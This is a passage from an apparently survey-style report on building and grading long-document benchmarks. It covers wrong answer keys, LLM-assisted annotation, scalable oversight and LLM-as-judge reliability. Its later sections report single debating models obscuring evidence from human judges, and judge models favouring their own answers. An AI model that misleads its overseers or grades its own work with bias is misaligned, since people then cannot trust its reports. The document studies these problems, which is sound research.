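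Suppose a pipeline drafts 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. A model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly, and its answers never match the wrong keys. If the pipeline keeps only the questions the model is marked wrong on, it keeps 190 with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

A better model makes this worse:

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share of wrong keys |
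|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses the effect as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong keys before filtering, c is the share of those wrong keys that survive, f is the share of all questions that survive, and θ is the share of wrong keys afterwards. In the example, θ is 0.05 × 1 / 0.24, or 21%. If the model made the same mistake as the key in a fifth of the faulty questions, c would be 0.8 and the share would be 17%. Correlated errors therefore weaken the effect when the filtering model resembles the one that wrote the keys, but only because the filter then counts some wrong answers as right.

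Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have relabelled since its release. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The label was wrong for 28% of the images that one older image classifier got wrong, and for 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images had a correct label and a single labelled object, which is the kind of image a difficulty filter is meant to find.

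The same pattern appears in text, which is closer than photographs to questions about novels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the 45 sentences to whose labels a large model assigned the lowest probability, 75% were mislabelled.

The share of faulty questions that remain depends heavily on how strict the filter is. CHASE's pipeline for document questions discards only half of the questions that a weaker model answers correctly twice. Discarding half of the solved questions in the example above would leave 570 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so 8% would be faulty. A much stricter filter that keeps only questions every current model fails would select strongly for wrong answer keys.

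Removing questions that a model can answer without the text can also leave faulty questions in the test. If the answer key is wrong, a model that remembers the novel gives the right answer, which doesn't match the key, so the question isn't removed.

Checking the answer keys before filtering reduces the problem, because fewer wrong keys remain when the filter is applied. *XL-DocBench* removed the easier questions from a set of 2,104 that experts had verified, leaving 1,519. Since 72% of the questions survived, this last filter could have multiplied the share of any remaining wrong keys by at most 1.4.

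A tester who can't check every draft should check the questions that models fail. In the example, reviewing all 240 questions that models failed would expose the 50 wrong answer keys, while reviewing 240 drafts at random would expose about 12. The questions that remain after this review are still difficult. When Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only those that two sets of human labels confirmed, the accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22% to only 44%.

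## Dividing the work between models and expert reviewers

Automatic checks leave some wrong answer keys in a test, so people still have to review the items. *LongBench Pro*, published in January 2026, used models to do the bulk of the reading and draft the items. People then selected, corrected and checked the drafts, which takes judgement. The test has 1,500 items on real documents in English and Chinese, at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

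### How LongBench Pro makes an item

The test covers 25 kinds of task, such as putting the shuffled parts of a story in order, listing the clauses on which two documents disagree, or finding every misspelled word in a text. Each kind has five items per language and length. An item goes through five steps:

1. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking) draft questions about a document, three per prompt. With each question they supply an answer, a reason why the question suits the task, and a worked solution that cites the text.
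2. An annotator checks that the question suits the task and uses the worked solution to check the answer. Small faults can be corrected, but a draft with larger ones is thrown out.
3. The annotator puts the question to all five models and normally discards it if they all answer correctly.
4. The annotator picks the best remaining draft, and an expert approves it or sends it back.
5. Five leading models answer the finished question, and two annotators separately review the key. They check each part of it, then search the models' answers for correct parts that it lacks. If either annotator reports a possible fault, an expert decides whether to rebuild the item.

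The experts are 12 of the 63 annotators. They have at least a year of annotation experience and two months of training on long texts, so they are specialists in annotation rather than in law or medicine. The pay was 50 yuan (about $7) an hour.

The last step relies on the researchers' observation that people are good at judging whether a given part of an answer is right, while models are good at suggesting parts that might be missing. Suppose the key lists five of the patients who die in the novel about Pell, the village doctor, and one model's answer includes a sixth. The annotator can read the paragraph about the sixth death in a minute or two and add it to the key. Without the model, the annotator would have to read the novel to find it.

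### The comparison on 50 documents

To test this method, the researchers took 50 documents spread across the tasks, lengths and languages. They made items from these documents with people alone, with models alone, and with both. Three experts then scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five qualities: fit with the task, dependence on the intended amount of text, difficulty, realism, and correctness of the answer key. Their agreement was 0.76, measured with a version of kappa for several raters.

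| Method | Average score | Marks out of 250 | Correctness of answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with models | 0.961 ± 0.042 | 240 | Highest |
| People alone | 0.948 ± 0.045 | 237 | Lowest, because of omissions |
| Models alone | 0.896 ± 0.054 | 224 | In between, because of invented answers |

The third column assumes that each method produced one item per document, with up to five marks per item. On that assumption, the two best methods are about three marks apart, and their spreads overlap almost completely. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 50 items, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between models alone and the other two methods.

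Models working alone came last overall, even though their answer keys were more accurate than those of people working alone. They lost marks for difficulty because nobody had removed the easy questions. People working alone may also have scored too high on difficulty. An item earned full marks for difficulty if at most one of five models answered it correctly, but a complete answer was marked wrong when the key was incomplete, so an omission in the key could raise an item's difficulty mark while lowering its correctness mark.

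The results on time are clearer. As documents got longer, people working alone took much longer, while people working with models took only slightly longer. *LongBench Pro* calls the increase for people working alone exponential, but each length tested is double the one before, so time proportional to length would also double at each step.

People working with models probably didn't read the documents in full, because their time rose only slightly as the documents grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the average adult rate, 8,000 tokens take 26 minutes to read and 256,000 take nearly 14 hours. The reviewers probably read the passages that the models cited and little else.

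### Omissions that models and people share

The researchers also audited 300 of the finished items, spread evenly over tasks, languages and lengths. They found the answer key fully correct for all but eight (97.3%), which suggests an error rate of about 1% to 5% for the whole test. They describe the faults as minor and put their effect on the overall score at 0.96 points out of 100.

Auditors can count only the faults they notice. If all the models overlook Pell's seventh lost patient, the annotators see six well-supported deaths and report no fault, so the expert never looks at the item again. An auditor who checks only the cited passages will also miss the omission, because finding it would require reading the novel while counting deaths.

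Reading every document in the audit once would take roughly 1,360 hours if Chinese takes as long to read as English. The auditors are unlikely to have done this. But 11 of the 25 kinds of task depend mainly on one part of the document, and leaving those out would reduce the reading to about 760 hours. At 50 yuan an hour, that would cost 38,000 yuan, or about $5,200, which is well within the budget of a large test. The reading would show whether 97.3% is close to the truth for questions about whole documents. For a few tasks, such as ranking words by how often they appear, a program can produce a complete answer key without anyone reading the documents.

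A tester can also estimate how much is missing by having a person and a model make separate lists. If the person finds five deaths, the model finds six, and four are on both lists, they have found seven in total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two such counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap. This gives 5 × 6 / 4 = 7.5 deaths, so the combined list is probably close to complete. The formula assumes that the person and the model miss deaths independently. If both tend to miss deaths that the novel barely mentions, the true number will be higher. The person must also make a list before seeing the model's, whereas LongBench Pro's annotators start from a model's draft.

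Shared omissions distort the tested models' scores. *LongBench Pro* scores most list answers with F1. If the answer key lists only five of the seven deaths, a model that lists the same five scores 100%, while one that lists all seven scores 83%.

### Whether the drafting models have an advantage

The models most likely to share the key's blind spots are the ones that drafted it, and they did very well on the test. Of the 46 models that the researchers compared, the five drafters came first, second, third, fourth and sixth:

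| Rank | Model | Score | Drafted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | Yes |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 72.6 | Yes |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.9 | Yes |
| 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.8 | Yes |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | No |
| 6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 67.0 | Yes |
| 7 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.2 | No |

One explanation is that the test favours the models that drafted it. A model is likely to agree with an answer it wrote, interpret an ambiguous question as it did when drafting it, and miss the same details again. Human reviewers remove clear errors, but they have no reason to change an answer based on one of two defensible readings.

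The other explanation is that these models are better. The researchers chose them as drafters because they were among the strongest available in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well on LongBench v2, which uses questions written by people. The rule for discarding easy questions lowers the drafters' scores, because nearly every remaining question is one that at least one of them got wrong. If answers were graded only as right or wrong, the rule would cap the five drafters' average score at about 80%. The limit is looser in practice because the scoring gives partial credit and the models answer the questions again, but it doesn't apply to other models.

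The scores fit the second explanation better, at least for the large gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted items and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not, yet they are only 1.6 points apart. This is weak evidence, because V3.1 comes from the same developer and may share some of V3.2's advantage. A small advantage would still matter for the ranking, since the models in fourth to seventh place, two of which drafted items, all fall within that 1.6-point range.

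A tester who recorded which model drafted each item could tell the two explanations apart. Suppose model A scores 80 on its own items and 70 on model B's, while B scores 72 on A's items and 78 on its own. A leads by eight points on its own items and trails by eight on B's. Greater strength alone can't explain this, because a stronger model should lead by about the same amount on both sets. A difference in difficulty can't explain it either, because both models answered the same items.

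This comparison should use the drafts from before the easy questions were removed. A drafter usually agrees with its own answer key, so a question usually stays in the test because one of the other four models failed it. This filtering alone would make each model look better on its own questions. The comparison also can't detect an advantage that all five drafters share over the other 41 models. To detect that, the tester needs questions that people wrote without help about the same documents. The researchers made such questions for their 50 documents, but it would take several hundred questions to detect a difference of a few points.

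### Other ways to divide the work

For the test *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions about 273 illustrated documents. Thirteen annotators answered them and marked the pages, regions and facts that support each answer. A model helped check this work, and two senior reviewers from outside the annotation team settled the remaining doubts. The finished test has 1,124 questions.

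This keeps the drafting model's omissions out of the first answer key. It is practical because the documents are fairly short, averaging 51 pages and 25,000 tokens of text. An annotator can read one in about 80 minutes and answer four questions about it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 78.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the model that wrote the questions, scored 76.0%.

Feng and colleagues also asked models to give supporting pages, regions and facts with each answer, which helps show how far reviewers can rely on a model's citations. GPT-5.4, which did best on this measure, gave complete evidence for only 29% of its correct answers, partly reliable evidence for 52% and completely unreliable evidence for 19%. The standard is strict because models must also mark the right area of the page. Even so, a reviewer who reads only what a model cites will often miss some of the relevant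 evidence, even when the answer is right.

The documents in *XL-DocBench* are about nine times as long, and models proposed both the questions and the answers. Then 194 experts with access to the full documents answered the questions again, marked the supporting pages and quotations, and repaired or removed faulty items. Of the 3,550 candidates, 2,104 passed. The 41% that didn't pass include questions that were ambiguous or had too little support, so 41% is not the error rate of the models' answers.

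In 218 of the finished items, the correct response is that the documents don't support an answer. Each of these items records which necessary condition is missing, so a reviewer knows what to search for. But to confirm that the condition appears nowhere, the reviewer would have to read the whole document, which would take about 12 hours on average.

An earlier test, *XL2Bench* (Ni, Cai and colleagues, 2024), used people mainly to fix what models could not. It took most of its nearly 650,000 questions directly from texts or existing datasets, and models wrote about 25,000. Checks on the model-written ones looked for obvious faults, such as a summary that included a character from a different novel. If a check found a fault, the model tried again, and people wrote the answer only if it failed a second time. This saves a lot of labour, but a plausible summary that leaves out an important event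 would pass.

*LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on online discussions, relies much more on people. One person writes the question and answer key, and a second answers the question without seeing the key. The two agreed on 1,419 of 1,553 items, or 91.4%. A third person examined the 134 disagreements, which led to the removal of 91 items. The second person's answer is therefore an independent check on the key. LongBench Pro's two annotators work separately from each other, but both start from the same key, so their approval is not independent of it.

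| Test | Questions | First answer key | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongSocialBench* | People | People | A second person answers without seeing the key |
| DocScope | Model | People | Senior reviewers settle doubts |
| *XL-DocBench* | Models | Models | Experts answer again and mark the evidence |
| *LongBench Pro* | Models | Models | Annotators correct the draft and add missing parts |
| XL2Bench (model-written items) | Models | Models | People check for inconsistencies and answer if the model fails again |

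A tester can also let people answer first and bring in the model afterwards. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for assessing documents against set criteria, hides the model's assessment until reviewers finish their own, so that they don't rely on the model too much. It then shows the two side by side with the differences marked. For test items, this order would keep the reviewer's judgment independent and still let the model suggest missing parts. But the reviewer would have to read the document first, which would take away most of the time saved by using a model.

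### Supervising work that people can't check alone

The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to help people supervise work they couldn't check alone. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried to do this with summaries of whole novels. Their model, GPT-3, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

A program cut each book into short sections, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries of neighbouring sections, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised those. They repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. To train the model, people wrote summaries at different levels of this process and chose the better of two summaries of the same text. They compared each summary only with its direct input, which was either a short section of the book or a set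 of lower-level summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Using people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per training example.

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

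Those scores are out of date because current models can read a whole novel at once, but the limits of the supervision still matter. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, and a person who saw no more than the model did might have accepted the mistake. Wu and colleagues also point out that a theme can consist of many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The seventh death among Pell's patients would probably be left out of the first-level summaries, so people checking the higher levels would never see it mentioned. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it back to the original passage, but an omission leaves no statement to trace.

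A model that supplies the evidence for its own answer can steer the person checking it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer. When the model argued for a wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when two models argued for opposing answers. Many of the human judges' errors happened because the single model obscured the relevant evidence. LongBench Pro's annotators also begin with evidence that a drafting model selected, although that model isn't instructed to mislead them. Answers from other models in the final review help for the same reason that an opposing model does, as long as those models noticed something the drafter didn't.

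*LongBench Pro* proposes a "critique of critique" for longer and more complex texts. One model criticises an answer, another criticises that criticism, and a person judges the last step, which should be smaller and easier than the original question. The researchers reported preliminary results in January 2026 and planned to publish more, but no follow-up on long texts appears to be public as of early December.

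*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge short exam questions more accurately when they review answers and critiques than when they answer directly. It recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced annotators. Some answered a question directly, others saw two answers and wrote a critique with their own conclusion, and others saw two answers and two critiques before deciding. Across these three conditions, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% on school mathematics, and from 72% to 79% to 84% on Chinese reading comprehension, where the time per question also fell from 18 minutes to 10.

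Much of this gain comes from the extra work behind each final decision. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took about the same total effort. In mathematics, critiques of critiques scored 91% and the majority vote 87%. In Chinese reading the two methods tied at 84%, and in English reading they were 0.2 points apart. Each subject had only 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. Reading is the closest of these tasks to checking a long document, and there critiques of critiques had no measurable benefit over a majority vote that took about the same effort. The English passages were also only 400 to 450 words long, so everyone could read the whole text.

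People gained more when the model answering was better than they were. On a harder English test, they scored 34% alone and 67% after seeing two answers from Qwen2.5-72B. The critiques helped them reach about the same score as the model itself, which got 66%.

The same study tested models as critics, and the results are relevant to shared omissions. Qwen2.5-14B reached the correct conclusion 98.4% of the time when given two correct answers, 55.5% when given one correct and one wrong, and 1.1% when given two wrong. Newer models are probably better critics, but the method still depends on at least one critic raising the right objection. If one critic claims that Pell loses a seventh patient and another denies it, a reviewer can settle the matter by reading a paragraph, but if every model counts six, there is no dispute to prompt that check.

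## Grading free-form answers with a model that reads the whole input

A program can grade a name or a number, but a summary or an explanation needs a grader who knows the text. Suppose a model summarises the novel about Pell, the village doctor, and writes that his sister forged the letter and that he forgave her after the trial. Someone who hasn't read the book can't tell that her son forged it, whether there was a trial, or whether the summary leaves out the most important event. Huang and colleagues excluded summaries from ATLAS because they found no reliable way to grade them.

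Testers who grade free-form replies use a judge model in one of three ways. The judge can compare the reply with a reference answer without seeing the input, read the whole input and decide whether the reply is right, or read the whole input and choose the better of two replies. For a short answer, the judge reads a few hundred tokens to make the comparison with a reference, while the other two methods require it to read the whole input for every verdict.

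### A fully automatic test on two novels

*Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, 2024) presented the first fully automatic pipeline of this kind, in which models wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the only leading model on general release that could read a whole long novel. They chose *Les Misérables* (732,000 tokens) for its length and Mayne Reid's *The Wild Huntress* (230,000 tokens) because it is less well known, so models were less likely to have learned about it in training.

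The pipeline starts with a program that finds every reference to each character, place and event, including pronouns. In one line of *Les Misérables*, it links "Sire" and "you" to one man, and "M. Myriel" and "I" to another. These entity chains show how often the book refers to each character, even in passages that never use the name. Starting with the most frequent entity, Gemini then writes questions that require reasoning over large parts of the book. Gemini is instructed not to name the entity, so the tested model has to work out who the question is about. The pipeline produced 1,117 questions on *Les Misérables* and 1,000 on *The Wild Huntress*.

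For absolute grading, Gemini reads the book, a question and one answer, and decides whether the book supports the answer. It doesn't need an answer key. The table shows the share of answers it accepted.

| Answering model | Text the model saw | *Les Misérables* | *The Wild Huntress* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 87.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3 | Retrieved passages | 85.6% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieved passages | 84.6% | 72.1% |
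| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole book | 92.2% | 90.0% |

Reading *Les Misérables* improved Gemini's score by less than five points, so Gemini could answer most of the questions about it from memory. The highest scores in both columns also come from Gemini grading its own answers, so they are probably too high.

### Ranking systems by pairwise comparison

Because the absolute scores were so close, Bohnet and colleagues also had Gemini compare answers in pairs, choosing one or rejecting both as non-factual. They used the same 200 random questions for every pair of systems, randomised the order of the two answers, and left out the cases where Gemini rejected both.

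To turn these verdicts into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which also rates chess and Go players. It gives each system i a strength γᵢ, and the probability that its answer beats one from system j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A program finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, it maximises

Σ wᵢⱼ [ln γᵢ − ln(γᵢ + γⱼ)]

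over all pairs. On *Les Misérables*, Gemini had a strength of 3.47 with the whole book and 0.82 with retrieved passages. The probability that the whole-book answer is better is therefore 3.47 / (3.47 + 0.82), or 81%. On absolute grades, Gemini with the book was only 4.5 points ahead of Gemini with no text at all.

The strengths also predict the results of other comparisons. Gemini with the whole book beat GPT-4 Turbo with retrieved passages 74% of the time, which puts GPT-4 Turbo's strength at about 1.2. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore beat Gemini about 60% of the time when both models have only retrieved passages.

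A model can have a high win rate and still answer most questions wrong. Suppose two models both give wrong answers to 150 of 200 questions, and the first wins 40 of the other 50 comparisons. The judge rejects both answers to each of the 150 questions, so those questions are left out of the win rate. The first model's win rate is therefore 80%, even though it answered at least three quarters of the questions wrong. A tester who publishes a pairwise ranking should also publish how often the judge rejected both answers.

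The method also takes a lot of compute. Seven systems make 21 pairs, so testing each pair on 200 questions requires 4,200 comparisons. With *Les Misérables* in every prompt, the judge would process about 3 billion tokens.

### What the reliability checks cover

Bohnet and colleagues checked the judges in several ways:

| Check | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo, without any text | 71.2% | 0.30 |
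| Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo, with retrieved passages | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Gemini repeated, with the whole book | 86% | 0.60 |
| Manual check of 300 grades based on reference answers | 95% | Not given |

In the first two checks, both models compared answers about *Les Misérables* that they had written without seeing the book. Retrieved passages seem to have improved agreement a lot, but much of the rise in kappa came from a drop in chance agreement, which the published figures imply fell from 59% to 51%. If it had stayed at 59%, kappa would have risen only to 0.40.

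This experiment was meant to test whether judges prefer their own answers. Agreement rates can't show this, since two judges may disagree on a quarter of the pairs either because each prefers its own answer or because many of the answers are about equally good.

Running the same judge repeatedly measures only its consistency. A judge that overlooks chapter 40 every time would consistently and wrongly blame Pell's sister. The 86% self-agreement rate does show that single verdicts are unreliable, since Gemini contradicted itself on about one in seven comparisons when given the same book. Averaging over 200 questions partly cancels these random errors but doesn't remove a systematic preference.

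The 95% figure comes from the easiest kind of grading, because those judges had reference answers and didn't read the book. It supports using a judge to match a reply to a good reference, but it doesn't show that a judge can find the correct answer in 732,000 tokens.

The closest test of the whole-text judge used 500 questions from NarrativeQA, whose question writers worked from summaries. Gemini answered them after reading the full books and scripts. Judges that relied on the reference answers accepted about 65% of its replies, and the whole-text judge accepted more. The researchers found that many reference answers were wrong because of the Wikipedia summaries behind them, and that in many of those cases the full text supported Gemini's reply. This is good evidence that a judge with the whole text can expose wrong reference answers. But Gemini was again grading itself, and leniency would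 also have raised its score. Without a count of the wrong reference answers, we can't tell how much of the difference they explain.

Both kinds of judge ranked the systems in broadly the same order, except that the whole-text judge rated Claude 3 with retrieved passages unusually highly. This was because Claude tended to add details, and the judge rated its answers above shorter ones even when both were correct.

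Newer judges still have this weakness. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on pairs of short answers in which either the better or the worse answer was more elaborate. When the worse answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell by 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (without reasoning), 19 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, and 13 points for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Jev's loss disappeared when it was given a reference answer.

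### Comparing replies with a reference

*HELMET*, a collection of long-input tests, grades both answers and summaries against references. To grade answers, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answers and the reply, but not the input. GPT-4o scored fluency as 0 or 1 and correctness from 0 to 3, and the final score was their product, rescaled to a maximum of 100. A fluent but partly correct answer, rated 1 for correctness, therefore scores 33.

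For summaries, GPT-4o splits the reference into separate claims and checks what share of them the new summary supports. It also checks what share of the new summary's sentences the reference supports. The final score is the F1 of these two shares, multiplied by a fluency score.

Grading with a model works much better than counting shared words, as ROUGE-L does. On one of the two sets of summaries, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, a small Llama model and GPT-4o had almost the same ROUGE-L scores, 17.3 and 17.0, but GPT-4o's judged score was 32.9, more than twice Llama's 15.3. Another model's output, which repeated one sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times, received a judged score of zero despite a ROUGE-L score of 12.3.

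Yen and colleagues compared the judge with people on ten summaries from each of two datasets, one of novels and one of legal cases. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for novels and 0.72 for legal cases on whether a summary covered the reference's points, and 0.91 and 0.83 on whether the reference supported the summary's sentences. These values are high, but the coverage figures are based on only 50 points per dataset. Most disagreements involved partly covered points, where the judge was more lenient than people about missing details such as names.

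A judge that sees only a reference can't tell a true addition from an invented one. Suppose the reference is "her son" and the reply is "Her son, because he resented Pell". HELMET instructs its judge not to penalise extra details that are relevant to the question, so an invented motive would get full marks. *InfoMem* (2026) instructs its judge to accept an answer only if nothing meaningful is missing or added, so the judge would reject the reply even if the motive were true. HELMET's summary score also counts a true sentence as unsupported if it describes an event that the reference omits.

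References help a judge model most when a question has one right answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with experts on replies averaging about 9,250 tokens. In one task, the judge had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the correct answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time without a reference and 89% with one. But in comparisons of research reports, where no single reference can define what is good, a reference lowered its agreement from 44% to 41%. Written grading criteria raised it to 57%.

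A model can write the reference answers. Subramanian found that one reference from GPT-5.6 improved many cheaper judges on short problems. For a long text, a model then reads the input once per question instead of once per reply, but an error in that reading affects the grade of every reply to the question.

### Summaries of whole books

To find out whether a summary is true, someone has to compare it with the book. Like NoCha, *FABLES* (2024) recruited people who had read recent books for pleasure. They labelled 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 books as faithful or unfaithful. Claude 3 Opus wrote the most faithful summaries, followed by GPT-4 Turbo.

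Judge models tested against the same labels couldn't reliably detect the unfaithful claims, even with the full book in the prompt. Most of these claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship, and checking them often required reasoning over long stretches of text. Current judges are probably much better at this, because checking one claim against a book is essentially the task in NoCha, on which models have improved greatly since 2024. But a judge's overall accuracy can hide a failure to detect false claims. If 95% of a summary's claims are true, a judge that accepts every claim is right 95% of the time and catches no errors.

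The readers in *FABLES* also reported that summaries left out key events and characters and gave too much weight to the end of the book. Checking a summary claim by claim doesn't reveal these faults, because every claim can be true even if the summary covers only the last three chapters.

An earlier method, *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023), measures only the coherence of a summary, so the grading model doesn't need to read the book. The model checks each sentence of the summary for problems, such as a character who appears without explanation, and the score is the share of sentences with no problems. This costs little to run and needs no reference summary, but a coherent summary of events that aren't in the book would score highly.

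### Right answers with faulty explanations

Explanations need a knowledgeable grader even when a program can check the final answer. In PRELUDE, models decide whether an invented backstory fits a novel. Yu and colleagues read the most accurate systems' explanations for 100 items and counted how often both the answer and the reasoning were right.

| Who answered | Text available | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
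|---|---|---|---|
| People | Book | 82% | 79% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Web | 63% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Retrieved passages | 66% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 69% | 43% |

The comparison is approximate because most of the models' answer scores are averages of three runs, while the last column comes from each model's best run. But that difference is too small to explain the gap. With only two possible answers, a model that reasoned soundly on 43% of the items and guessed the rest would get about 71% right, slightly more than Gemini did. So Gemini's answers without sound reasoning were no more accurate than guesses.

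Faulty reasoning is less surprising from a model that hasn't seen the book, but giving DeepSeek-R1 retrieved passages didn't help. Ranking systems by their answers alone can also be misleading, since Deep Research had the lowest answer score in the table but the best reasoning of the automated systems. Yu and colleagues checked only the best outputs because the work was so laborious, which is why testers would like to have a judge model do it.

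### How accuracy changes with input length

A judge that reads the whole input may get worse as the input grows, as any other model may. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LongRM* with Long-RewardBench, which gives the judge a text, a question and several replies. They tested four open models on pairs of replies, with 150 items in each of seven length ranges up to 128,000 tokens. Most did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, and one was nearly 100% accurate on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, and none recovered consistently on longer texts.

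At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one of the two tasks. Guessing would have done far better, so poor understanding can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues found that judges often stopped using the required reply format on long inputs, so a program couldn't read their verdicts to score them.

The labels in this test are also doubtful. The "better" reply is the one that scored higher on an automatic measure, which for summaries was ROUGE-L. A judge that correctly prefers a good summary worded differently from the reference could therefore be marked wrong. On the full test, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the labelled reply in only 57.5% of summary pairs and 37.9% of safety pairs. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, its below-chance score on the safety pairs may be due to bad labels.

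In November 2026, Subramanian published results for newer judges on 216 items from this test:

| Judge | 4,000 tokens (59 items) | 8,000 (59) | 16,000 (48) | 32,000 (41) | 64,000 (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
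| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |

Accuracy no longer drops suddenly at 4,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 shows no clear decline up to 32,000 tokens. Haiku, the smallest of these models, was 75% accurate on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens and 58% on longer ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions of GPT-5.6 differ by a single item in the last column, so we can conclude very little from it. Because the doubts about the labels also apply here, these results are better evidence of how accuracy changes with length than of how good each judge is.

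In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), judges also became less accurate as the material they graded got longer, measured in characters. Weaker judges had particular trouble spotting statements that the source didn't support.

None of these accuracy measurements goes beyond 128,000 tokens, an eighth of a modern context window. To measure a judge's accuracy on longer inputs, a tester can take replies known to be correct, change one detail in each, and count how many of the changes the judge catches at each length.

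### Self-preference

Judges also tend to favour their own model's answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This held even for judges whose answers were among the weakest, and neither answer quality nor presentation order explained it.

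A bias of 1.22 positions is large enough to change a ranking. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, a range of only 1.25 positions. If one of those five were the only judge, its bias could move it from the bottom of the group to near the top. Averaging all eight judges reduces the effect on each model to about 0.15 positions, and because every model gets a similar advantage, much of that effect cancels out.

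Hiding the models' names isn't always enough to prevent self-preference. In the medical study, the bias didn't depend on telling the judges who wrote what. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared under blind grading. Its judges scored selections that models had made rather than text they had written, so there was little style to recognise. Together, the results suggest that judges respond to familiar writing. Names also matter. In the same paper, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

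Detailed grading criteria don't remove self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when judges graded against a list of specific requirements. On two of its tests, covering health questions and code, the bias grew with the length of the reply. If this also holds for book summaries, self-preference will be worst where people are least able to check the grades.

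Choosing a judge from another developer avoids the most direct form of the bias, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. It also warns that a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. To distinguish bias from a real difference in quality, a tester needs questions with known answers, and can then compare how often the judge accepts wrong answers from its own model and from other models.

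### Human agreement as the yardstick

Testers usually justify a judge by showing that it agrees with people, so the quality of the human grading matters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated text. It checked them for 20 details that a reader needs to interpret or repeat such an evaluation, such as the number of annotators and the instructions they received. The median paper gave seven. Mei and colleagues would expect about 15 or 16, since not all 20 apply to every study.

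Only 46% of the papers reported how well the annotators agreed with each other. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is doing badly or agrees with them as often as another person would. About half of the papers included the instructions for annotators, and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals.

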